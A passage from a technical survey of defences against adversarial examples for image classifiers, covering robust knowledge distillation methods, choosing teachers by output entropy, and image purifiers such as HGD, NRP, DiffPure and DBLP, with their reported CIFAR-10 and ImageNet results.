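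Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, therefore added a third term to the loss, the distance between the two networks' gradients with respect to the input. On CIFAR-10 this raised a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under PGD from 5.97% to 17.81% and also raised its clean accuracy. They prove that the student is at least as robust as the teacher if its distillation loss is exactly zero on every input and both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. No real network meets the first condition, because the loss includes the cross-entropy with the true label, which is zero only if the student gives that label a probability of exactly 1.

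A second bound needs neither assumption. It limits the gap between the two networks' losses under attack to the sum of their clean losses, the budget times the distance between their gradients, and two terms for how far each network departs from linearity within the budget. Ordinary distillation does not directly reduce the distance between the gradients or either network's departure from linearity.

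### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' own solution, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), puts the attack back into training. For each batch of images it works as follows:

1. Take the teacher's soft labels for the unaltered images.
2. Attack the student with 10 steps of PGD, which raise its cross-entropy loss on the true labels.
3. Compute the divergence between the teacher's output on each unaltered image and the student's output on the attacked version.
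4. Update the student's weights to reduce this divergence.

The loss is

α · t² · KL( T_t(x) ‖ S_t(x + δ) ) + (1 − α) · CE( S_t(x), y )

In most experiments α was 1, which removes the second term. The remaining term resembles the divergence in TRADES, except that the target comes from a fixed teacher instead of the network being trained.

The next table gives the original CIFAR-10 results for MobileNetV2, measured with the same PGD test as before. The WideResNet-34-10 teacher is the one trained with TRADES.

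| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| ARD, same teacher, α = 0.95 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| ARD, robust ResNet-18 teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD, standard ResNet-18 teacher | 84.18% | 44.61% |

The student has about 5% as many parameters as the WideResNet and needs 1.4% as many operations to classify an image. With α = 0.95, it beat TRADES on both measures, but only by 1.1 and 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100, ARD raised the student's accuracy under PGD from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to its teacher's 28.36%. A student can also become more robust than its teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled a robust ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. But ARD takes as long as adversarial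 training, and Shao and colleagues could not get it to converge on ImageNet.

Later methods changed the attack, the target or the weight of the teacher's signal:

- RSLAD (2021) drops the true labels, so the attack pushes the student's output away from the teacher's soft label instead.
- IAD (2021) relies less on the teacher for images where the teacher's output under attack seems unreliable.
- AdaAD (2023) looks for the perturbation on which teacher and student differ most, then trains the student to match the teacher's output on that same perturbed image.

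IGDM (2025) extends these methods by also comparing how the two networks' outputs change when the image changes, much as Shao and colleagues compare gradients.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested all of them in *CARD* under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 student. Their teacher, a WideResNet-28-10, has 84.57% clean accuracy and 53.77% robust accuracy.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
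|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.17% | 49.18% |
| ARD | 83.43% | 49.49% |
| IAD | 83.21% | 49.22% |
| RSLAD | 82.44% | 51.90% |
| AdaAD | 84.05% | 51.90% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 82.81% | 52.75% |

ARD and IAD have almost the same robust accuracy as TRADES here, but the best method comes within about a percentage point of the teacher. A smaller student, MobileNetV2, gains more from ARD, reaching 48.34% with it compared with 46.51% with TRADES.

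### A standard and a robust teacher together

A robust teacher passes on its weaknesses too, including its lower clean accuracy. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, compared robust teachers with standard ones. In their method, Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD), the student learns from attacked images x′, and its target is a mixture of the teacher's output on the same attacked image and the true label:

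target = α · T(x′) + (1 − α) · y

Teacher and student were both ResNet-18 networks. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (PGD training) | 84.22% / 46.99% | 56.91% / 19.67% |
| Standard | 86.28% / 44.63% | 62.09% / 19.56% |
| Adversarially trained | 82.70% / 47.66% | 56.87% / 24.61% |

The standard teacher raised clean accuracy and the robust teacher raised robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 each teacher also lowered the other measure, but on CIFAR-100 these losses were negligible. Maroto and colleagues suggest that soft labels are more useful on CIFAR-100 because many of its classes resemble one another.

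AKD replaces T(x′) with a weighted average of the outputs of standard and robust teachers. These outputs can conflict. Suppose fine details show that a photograph is of a cat, but a perturbation within the budget could erase them. The standard teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and "dog" 0.01. The robust teacher doesn't use these details and gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.50, so a student that matches it alone mislabels the photograph. An equal mixture gives "cat" 0.715 and "dog" 0.255, but to match it the student has to use the details, which an attacker can then exploit.

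The weights of the two teachers set the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but changing them does not remove the conflict. A similar conflict can arise with a single teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues added a term to ARD that trains the student to match the teacher on unaltered images, clean accuracy rose slightly and robust accuracy fell sharply.

A teacher adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget can be better than a standard one. When Maroto and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 teacher with a budget of 2/255, its student reached 86.59% clean and 45.42% robust accuracy, slightly more on both measures than the standard teacher's student. Li and colleagues describe a method, CIARD (2025), that trains the student with both a clean and a robust teacher and keeps updating the robust one during that training.

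### Stronger teachers, weaker students

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested whether a more robust teacher produces a more robust student, using 15 teachers from RobustBench and six distillation methods. The table below shows the results for four teachers with RSLAD and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the last column shows how far the student's accuracy under PGD fell from its best value to its final one.

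| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable images | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% | 5.44 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% | 7.01 points |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% | 0.15 points |

The WideResNet-94-16, the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues, leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. Its student was less robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES without a teacher, which reached 46.46% robust accuracy.

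Teacher size cannot be the main reason these students differ in robust accuracy, although the usual explanation had been that a small student cannot imitate a much larger teacher. Four of the 15 teachers had the same design, WideResNet-28-10, but their students' robust accuracy ranged from 41.08% to 49.56%. Another teacher was a ResNet-18, like its student, and that student reached only 45.33%.

Lee and Chung looked instead at how the teacher responds to attacks on the student. Let δ_S be the perturbation that an attack finds for the student, and δ_T the one it finds for the teacher. They call an image transferable if

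KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x) ) ≥ KL( T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T) )

An image is transferable if the teacher's output under the student's perturbation is at least as close to its output under its own perturbation as to its output on the unaltered image. For example, suppose the teacher gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 on the unaltered image, and 0.50 each under its own perturbation. If the student's perturbation changes them to 0.65 and 0.35, the divergence is 0.227 from the unaltered output and 0.046 from the output under the teacher's own perturbation, so the image is transferable. If it changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergences are 0.012 and 0.270, so the image is not transferable.

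The teacher tends to stay very confident on images that are not transferable, so its soft labels for them are almost hard labels. Lee and Chung found that this makes the result of training unstable. They trained students on different halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how much the students' outputs under attack differed. The difference was about 50 times as large with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher as with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher.

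These comparisons alone do not show that confidence causes the problem, because the teachers differ in many other ways. In another experiment, Lee and Chung changed only the confidence, by mixing more and more of the true label into the outputs of the WideResNet-70-16, a good teacher. The students' instability rose steadily, and robust overfitting tended to rise with it.

Discarding non-transferable images loses useful training data. With the WideResNet-94-16 teacher, Lee and Chung trained a student on all images for 90 epochs, then continued with only the 4,839 transferable ones. Robust accuracy was 44.00%, compared with 44.42% for all 50,000 images, and clean accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%.

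Their remedy, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), keeps every image but weights its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output p on the attacked image:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. An image with class probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 gets a weight of 0.647, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.056, so the first counts nearly 12 times as much. Entropy is a substitute for transferability, because computing δ_T would require a separate attack on a large teacher. Lee and Chung prove a bound that connects entropy to transferability, but they concede that the bound can be meaningless for overconfident teachers and call the weighting a heuristic.

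With the WideResNet-94-16 teacher, SAAD reached 50.34% robust accuracy, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier method. SAAD also averages the student's weights late in training, which by itself tends to reduce robust overfitting, so the new weighting may account for only part of the gain. A variant that also matches the teacher's outputs on unaltered images, mainly where the teacher is confident, raised clean accuracy from 84.27% to 85.54% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

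SAAD helps most when the teacher is poor. With a good teacher it reached 52.69%, against 52.55% for the best earlier method. Plain RSLAD with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher also did better than SAAD with the most robust teacher, so for anyone who can choose the teacher, picking a good one is probably the first step.

### Images the student cannot learn robustly

Low transferability describes a bad teacher but does not explain why confident soft labels harm the student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the harm to a particular group of training images. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They then attacked all 50,000 training images with 10 steps of PGD against each network at its peak robust accuracy.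 Images that all 60 networks misclassified form the "robustly unlearnable" set, and those that all 60 classified correctly form the learnable set.

They repeated this for four designs.

| Network | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The unlearnable set shrinks as the network grows, so the images are not simply mislabelled or corrupted. For ResNet-18, the set grew from 38 images at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 7,865 at 10/255.

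If training continues past the peak, the network eventually fits even the "unlearnable" images, but apparently by memorising them. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of ResNet-18's 5,217 unlearnable images and trained the network with PGD. It still reached nearly 100% accuracy on these images under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of the same number of learnable images, test accuracy became much worse. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore seem to contribute almost nothing to robustness.

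A confident teacher encourages this memorisation. At temperature 1, the pull on each of the student's scores is the teacher's probability minus the student's. Suppose the student gives the correct label a probability of 0.20 on an attacked image that it cannot learn robustly. The upward pull on that label's score is 0.80 with a hard label, 0.75 with a teacher that gives the label 0.95, and only 0.05 with a teacher that gives it 0.25. Under a strong pull, the student fits accidental details of that one image, and an attacker can later exploit its sensitivity to them.

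### The theorem and its assumptions

Lee and Chung prove that this can happen in a simplified problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of several patches, one containing a signal and the others random noise. In most training inputs the signal is αy·u, and in a few it is αy·v, where u and v are perpendicular directions and α is now the signal's strength. The student is a two-layer network whose weights have no component along v, so it cannot detect the second signal.

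Both teachers classify inputs with the u signal correctly and with high confidence. The "bad" teacher is more accurate overall because it also does this for inputs with the v signal, while the "good" teacher gives each label a probability of one half on those inputs.

The proof also requires that

- the number of values in a patch, d, is at least roughly the square of the number of training inputs,
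- the signal is strong compared with the noise, and the budget lies between the noise's standard deviation and the signal's strength,
- the training attack changes only the patch with the signal,
- the confident teacher's scores grow at least in proportion to d, which makes its soft labels practically hard,
- training lasts long enough for memorisation to happen.

Under these conditions, both students learn the u signal with high probability. The good teacher's student has robust error close to zero on new inputs with that signal, at least up to a time limit well after the other student starts to memorise. The bad teacher's student memorises the noise in at least one v input, and its robust error on the same new inputs is at least about one half, no better than guessing. Adversarial training without a teacher fails in the same way if the training data include v inputs, and succeeds otherwise.

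The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but it assumes the most important part, that the student cannot detect v. All the new inputs contain u, so the good teacher's student also loses nothing by ignoring v. With photographs, however, difficult images appear in the test set too.

The size of a real student also probably does not set such a firm limit. One of the teachers on Lee and Chung's list is a PreActResNet-18, about as large as their ResNet-18 student. It reached 58.50% robust accuracy by training on 100 million generated images, while no student in their 15-teacher comparison exceeded 54%. Some images that a ResNet-18 cannot learn robustly from CIFAR-10 alone may become learnable with more data.

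Experiments on real images support the mechanism. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in a training set with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting became much worse in PGD training and with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, but hardly changed with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher. The student trained with the WideResNet-34-10 stayed below 100% accuracy on its attacked training images, which suggests that it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

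### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If this account is right, a good teacher should be uncertain about the images that the student cannot learn robustly. Lee and Chung turn this into a selection rule. Because training 60 networks takes a lot of compute, they train one network with PGD, keep the checkpoint with peak performance, and collect the training images that it misclassifies under attack. They then attack these images, compute the average entropy of each candidate teacher's outputs, and choose the teacher with the highest average.

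In a test on 19 public models, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's own clean or robust accuracy did not predict the student's robust accuracy. The next table gives the entropy for the four teachers above and the robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 students at two budgets. With ten classes, the highest possible entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30.

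| Teacher | Entropy | Student at 2/255 | Student at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1.906 | 80.18% | 55.47% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1.582 | 81.42% | 53.48% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 0.872 | 79.89% | 44.39% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.198 | 79.46% | 41.85% |

At 2/255, where hardly any images are unlearnable, the choice of teacher makes little difference. This is what the account predicts.

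The rule makes sense only for teachers that are already robust. A network that gave every class the same probability on every image would have the highest possible entropy, but a student could not learn to classify images from it. Lee and Chung considered only teachers more robust than the student could become through PGD training or TRADES.

The choice of teacher can matter more than the choice of method. Lee and Chung tried five distillation methods with a low-entropy teacher (66.10% robust accuracy) and a high-entropy one (57.71%). Under AutoAttack, students of the low-entropy teacher averaged 40.68% robust accuracy, while students of the high-entropy teacher averaged 50.59%. With either teacher, the best and worst methods differed by less than six points.

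Early stopping would have removed part of this difference. Under PGD, the two groups of students were 12.5 points apart at the end of training, but only 5.8 points apart at their peaks. Stopping early also makes a network a better teacher. When Lee and Chung distilled a ResNet-18 into a new ResNet-18, using the teacher's weights from its peak reduced robust overfitting in the student, while using its final weights increased the overfitting.

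### Refining the teacher with the student's outputs

All these methods except CIARD leave the teacher as it is. CARD, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the student to improve the teacher. It has three stages:

1. Train the student with an existing method such as AdaAD.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher for 20 epochs on targets that the student supplies.
3. Freeze the new teacher and train the same student for another 30 epochs.

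The loss in the second stage is

KL( S(x) ‖ T(x_adv) ) + λ · KL( S(x_inv) ‖ T(x) )

In the first term, x_adv is the perturbed image on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's output on the unaltered image. The teacher learns to reduce that difference. In the second term, x_inv is an "inverse adversarial example", an image altered within the budget to improve the student's answer. The student's output on x_inv becomes the teacher's target for the unaltered image.

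A weaker network could easily pass its mistakes on to a stronger one. Li and colleagues prove that the teacher gives the correct label if the student's target favours that label by a margin m and the divergence between target and teacher is less than m²/2. If the target gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of 0.70 and "dog" 0.20, m is 0.5 and the divergence must be below 0.125. If m is only 0.1, the divergence must be below 0.005. The theorem does not cover cases where the student is wrong, and it does not guarantee that the teacher improves.

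The gains from CARD are small. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher on CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of an AdaAD-trained ResNet-18 from 51.90% to 52.26%, and a second cycle gave 52.22%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the robust accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student from 25.55% to 26.40%, but 30 more epochs with the unchanged teacher raised it to 26.15%. Refining the teacher therefore added only 0.25 points of robust accuracy, but 1.15 points of clean accuracy.

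When Li and colleagues instead refined the teacher with true labels, the ResNet-18 student's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 58.91% to 61.85%, but its robust accuracy fell from 27.80% to 23.64%. Training on hard labels tends to make a teacher more confident, so this result fits Lee and Chung's explanation, although Li and colleagues did not measure the teacher's entropy on the images that the student could not learn.

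## Purifiers and the signals used to train them

A purifier takes an image that may be adversarial and produces an altered image of the same size, which the existing classifier then labels. That classifier stays in place, whereas a student that learns from a robust teacher has to replace it.

### What a purifier has to achieve

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, write the aim as

max over P of p( y | P(x + δ) )

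where P is the purifier and p is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label y. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Nothing in the formula requires the purified image to equal the original x. If F(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, purification succeeds when

F( P(x + δ) ) = F(x)

A purifier normally processes every image, attacked or not, so this should also hold for δ = 0. If the classifier mislabels the original image, it will also mislabel a perfect restoration of it.

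The purifier and the classifier together form a single classifier, F(P(x)), so any limit that the data place on robust classifiers applies to the pair. In an extreme case, a purifier could recognise the cat in an attacked photograph and output a stock picture of a cat. This would satisfy the definition, but the purifier would itself have to classify the image robustly.

One purifier can serve several classifiers without any of them being retrained. But each image takes longer to process, the purifier may remove real detail along with the perturbation, and clean accuracy usually falls. In *AID-Purifier*, Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021) timed three purifiers on single CIFAR-10 images and found that they took from 0.13 to 40.5 seconds per image.

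### Pixel reconstruction

The most obvious training signal is the difference between the purified image and the original, which makes the purifier an ordinary denoiser:

loss = ‖P(x + δ) − x‖₁

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tested two purifier designs on ImageNet. The first was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small internal representation and then rebuilds it. The compression lost so much detail that the accuracy of the classifier, Inception v3, fell from 76.7% to 58.3% on clean images. The second was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the compression. This design also estimated only the perturbation to subtract, not the whole image. With the U-Net, clean accuracy was 75.3%.

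Under attacks with a budget of 16/255, the U-Net reduced the average error per pixel value from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without any purifier. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-Net, yet accuracy with it was 36.7%.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's activations on purified and original images. The small error left after purification grew from layer to layer, much more than random noise did, and at the top layer it was nearly as large as with no purification.

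The linear classifier from the first section shows how this can happen. An aligned perturbation of 8/255 shifts its score by 1.9. If a purifier removes 60% of the perturbation and the rest stays aligned, the score still shifts by 0.77. Random noise of the same size as the remainder would typically shift it by only 0.014, yet the pixel loss is the same in both cases.

### Matching a classifier's features

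Liao and colleagues therefore measured the error inside the classifier instead:

loss = ‖f(P(x + δ)) − f(x)‖₁

Here f(x) is the classifier's output at a chosen layer, either the last convolutional layer or the scores. The classifier stays frozen, but the gradient passes back through it to the purifier. The resulting High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser (HGD) is an early case of a classifier guiding a purifier, and its training needs no labels. A version trained for comparison uses cross-entropy on the true labels.

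The small training set had 30,000 ImageNet photographs and 210,000 attacked versions of them. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy on clean images and on images attacked with a budget of 16/255. The "familiar" attacks used networks, including Inception v3 itself, that were also used to make the attacked training images. The "transferred" attacks used a network that was not.

| Defence | Clean | Familiar attacks | Transferred attacks |
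|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Purifier, pixel loss | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Purifier, last convolutional layer | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Purifier, scores | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Purifier, true labels | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.1% |
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

HGD cancelled much of the perturbation and added changes of its own that made the image easier to classify. It did not restore the original, since the purified images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones. This is why the definition requires only the same label.

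HGD also worked with a classifier that had not guided it. A purifier guided by Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy under the familiar attacks from 38.4% to 71.7%, while one guided by the ResNet itself reached 72.9%. Liao and colleagues also trained a purifier on 750 ImageNet classes, and it raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%. An entry based on HGD won a 2017 defence contest with 107 teams.

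None of these attacks took the purifier into account. Liao and colleagues call some of them "white-box", but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" is the proper term, because the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Li, Xiao and colleagues later attacked HGD and a CIFAR-10 classifier together in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019). Accuracy under PGD was 9.7%, no better than the classifier's 10.4% without a purifier.

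### Adversarial training of the purifier

HGD learned from a fixed collection of attacked images, which does not change as the purifier's own weaknesses change. Li, Xiao and colleagues applied the min-max objective to the purifier instead:

min over φ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, P_φ(x + δ), y) + λ · D(P_φ(x), x) ]

Training changes only the purifier's weights φ, while the classifier's weights θ stay fixed. At every update, PGD attacks the purifier and classifier as a single network. The loss's second term, weighted by λ, penalises the purifier for altering clean images, with D measuring the difference. λ is 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on MNIST, where clean accuracy stayed high without the penalty.

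The next table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD on 1,000 test images, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% / 1.6% | 89.2% / 10.4% |
| HGD | 98.3% / 1.3% | 83.3% / 9.7% |
| Adversarially trained purifier | 99.1% / 94.8% | 63.5% / 43.6% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% / 97.2% | 71.1% / 48.2% |

The purifier gained most of the robustness that adversarial training gives a classifier, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by 25.7 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 18.1. For someone with a single classifier to protect, adversarially training that classifier gave better robustness and clean accuracy than using the purifier.

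The purifier's advantage is that it can be reused with other classifiers. On MNIST, the same purifier gave three other convolutional classifiers between 88% and 91% accuracy under PGD. A classifier with no convolutional layers reached only 71.8%, but this rose to 85.4% when the purifier was trained with three convolutional classifiers. Li, Xiao and colleagues did not test reuse on CIFAR-10, where it would be harder.

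The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) of 2020 does without labels altogether. Naseer, Khan and colleagues, in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, attack the features of VGG, an older ImageNet network whose weights stay frozen. The attack looks for the perturbation within the budget that moves these features farthest from their values on the clean image. The purifier then learns to undo the damage, with the loss

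loss = ‖f(P(x′)) − f(x)‖₁ + 0.01 · ‖P(x′) − x‖₂ − 0.005 · ln σ( C(P(x′)) − C(x) )

where x′ is the attacked image, f gives the VGG features and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. C is a critic, a second network that learns to tell purified images from real ones. Naseer and colleagues call the last term the "adversarial loss", but the adversary there is the critic, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), and not an attacker.

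The NRP paper describes the whole procedure as a min-max problem. However, the attack passes only through the frozen VGG network and not through the purifier, so the training images are not tailored to the purifier's weaknesses, unlike those in Li, Xiao and colleagues' method. Most of the tests used transferred attacks. The strongest of these fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier 82.6% of the time with HGD in front of it, and 31.9% with NRP. Because its training uses no labels, NRP can also protect other kinds of model. It raised an object detector's average precision under one attack from 8.1% to 50.3%, but lowered it on clean images from 59.9% to 54.4%.

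Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start from a purifier that can already fill in missing parts of images. A random transformation t first damages the input, for instance by adding noise and blanking out patches, to break up any perturbation. The purifier repairs the damage. Lin and colleagues then fine-tune it on FGSM examples with

loss = L_gen + 0.1 · max over δ of CE( F(P(t(x + δ))), y )

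L_gen is the loss from the purifier's original training. In the GAN-based version, it includes a critic term and a pixel term. During fine-tuning, the pixel term compares the purified image with the attacked image, not the clean one. The purifier may therefore reproduce some of the perturbation, as long as the classifier still gives the right label.

The table shows what fine-tuning added for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and then accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

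| Random transformation | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Blank patches | 93.36% / 0.00% | 93.36% / 36.72% |
| Noise and blank patches | 84.18% / 70.90% | 90.04% / 84.57% |
| Noise, with every patch blanked in turn | 75.98% / 70.70% | 80.02% / 72.07% |

Heavier damage destroys more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, so the middle option works best. With a WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85%, with 90.62% clean accuracy. These tests used only 512 images, so the margin of error is about four points. AutoAttack is also unreliable for defences with random steps.

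### Generative models of clean images

A purifier can also learn what clean images look like without ever seeing an attack. In principle, this should make it less dependent on the type of perturbation. DiffPure, from 2022, does this with a diffusion model. Training such a model starts by mixing a clean image with random noise n:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n

ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises, so x_t contains less of the image and more noise. A network learns to estimate the noise, usually with the loss ‖n̂(x_t, t) − n‖². To purify an attacked image, DiffPure adds noise up to a chosen t and then removes it step by step. The added noise is supposed to mask the perturbation, and the denoising rebuilds a plausible clean image from what remains visible.

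Hiding an aligned perturbation takes a lot of noise. For the earlier linear classifier with a budget of 8/255, the noise in each pixel value at ᾱ = 0.8 is about 16 times as large as the perturbation, but most of it cancels in the score. The noise typically shifts the score by 0.50, while the perturbation shifts it by 1.72. The two shifts become equal only near ᾱ = 0.25, where the picture has half its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise this strong also hides real details of the same size and shape as the perturbation.

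Huang and colleagues describe the same dilemma. Attacked and clean images become indistinguishable only after long noising, but DiffPure's experiments show that too much noise destroys the content. The many denoising steps are also slow. They take about 53 seconds per image in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, while their method, Diffusion Bridge Distillation for Purification (DBLP), takes about 0.2 seconds.

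DBLP starts from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and trains it to jump from a noisy image to a clean one in very few steps. It works on a compressed representation z of the image. During training, an attack on a ResNet-50 supplies a perturbation a, and the noisy input is

z̃_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n + c_t · a

c_t = ᾱ_T(1 − ᾱ_t) / ( √ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_T) )

At t = 0, c_t is zero and the path ends at the clean image. At the noisiest point, T, c_t equals √ᾱ_T, the factor by which the perturbation is scaled when an attacked image is noised. One loss term makes the outputs from neighbouring points on this path agree, and another pulls them towards the clean z. DBLP also uses a map of the image's edges to preserve detail.

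With DBLP as the purifier, a ResNet-50 had 78.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.55% without a purifier. With DBLP, accuracy was 75.6% under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. At 8/255, it was 74.2% under ordinary PGD but 63.0% under Diff-PGD, an attack that itself uses a diffusion model. With DiffPure, accuracy under Diff-PGD was 53.8%.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, purify by changing the image directly. They use a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. Perturbations disturb the relationships between patches and raise the reconstruction error L_rec, so the method takes repeated steps to lower it:

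x ← clip( x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(x)) )

This is PGD in the opposite direction, with a different loss. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion-based reconstruction model with a WideResNet-28-10 reached 92.03% clean accuracy and 50.57% under a 200-step PGD attack that averages its gradients over 20 random draws. Fine-tuning the reconstruction model with a classification loss, as in AToP, raised these figures to 93.11% and 62.13%. The fine-tuned version reached 75.83% under AutoAttack, almost 14 points higher than under the averaged PGD attack, so AutoAttack overestimated its robustness. AToP's 72.85% may be too high for the same reason.

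### Four ways to combine adversarial training with purification

Papers on purification use adversarial training in four different places, and their robust accuracies mean different things as a result.

| Arrangement | Trained | Frozen | Discarded after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained purifier (Li, Xiao and colleagues; AToP) | The purifier, on attacked images | The classifier | Any critic |
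| Adversarially trained classifier behind a purifier (AID-Purifier) | First the classifier, then the purifier | The classifier, while the purifier trains | Nothing |
| Adversarially trained network that cleans its own input (TPAP) | One network | That network, at test time | Nothing |
| Adversarially trained teacher for a purifier | First the teacher, then the purifier | The teacher and the classifier, while the purifier trains | The teacher |

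AID-Purifier is a small network attached to two layers of a trained classifier. It learns to estimate the probability that an input is adversarial, using binary cross-entropy on clean images, attacked images and mixtures of the two. At test time, it changes the input in ten small steps to lower this probability, keeping the result within a fixed distance of the original.

Most of the robustness comes from the classifier. On CIFAR-10, AID-Purifier raised the worst accuracy over four attacks from 51.64% to 52.65% for a PGD-trained classifier, from 55.32% to 56.05% for a TRADES-trained one, and from 0% to only 1.35% for a standard one. The gains on SVHN were much larger, and the PGD-trained classifier went from 22.63% to 49.85%. But that classifier had probably trained badly, since its clean accuracy was only 67.39% without the purifier and 89.20% with it. AID-Purifier trains in about 15 minutes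 on CIFAR-10.

TPAP (Test-Time Pixel-Level Adversarial Purification) has no separate purifier. Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, deliberately train a classifier on FGSM examples until it reaches catastrophic overfitting, where it handles FGSM almost perfectly and fails against PGD. (They call this "robust overfitting", which usually means something else.) At test time, the network predicts a label ŷ, takes one FGSM step away from it, and classifies the result:

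x_pur = x + ξ · sign(∇ₓ CE(F(x), ŷ))

If the image is clean, the predicted label ŷ is usually right, and the step away from it produces an FGSM example, which this network can classify. If PGD has attacked the image, ŷ is usually wrong, and moving away from it tends to bring back the correct label. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the step raised accuracy on PGD examples from 0.18% to 79.06% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.08 percentage points. But accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 94.41% to 61.41%, because the second step pushes the image further in the direction of the first.

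TPAP depends on a network whose gradients mislead PGD, so the 79.06% figure is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who plans for the cleaning step. It also can't protect an existing classifier, because the same network has to both clean the image and label it.

A purifier with a teacher learns to match the outputs of an adversarially trained network, and a separate, standard classifier labels the purified images. The teacher's lower clean accuracy then affects the results only through what the purifier learns from it. HGD's 2017 contest entry came close to this arrangement. Two of the four networks that guided its purifiers were adversarially trained, but Liao and colleagues kept them as the classifiers.

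## A purifier taught by an adversarially trained model

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Distillation-Based Purification*, Koo, Chae and Lee (2023) used two teachers to train a purifier for CIFAR-10. One teacher learned to restore attacked images, and the other learned to reproduce clean ones. The purifier protects an unchanged ResNet-56 classifier.

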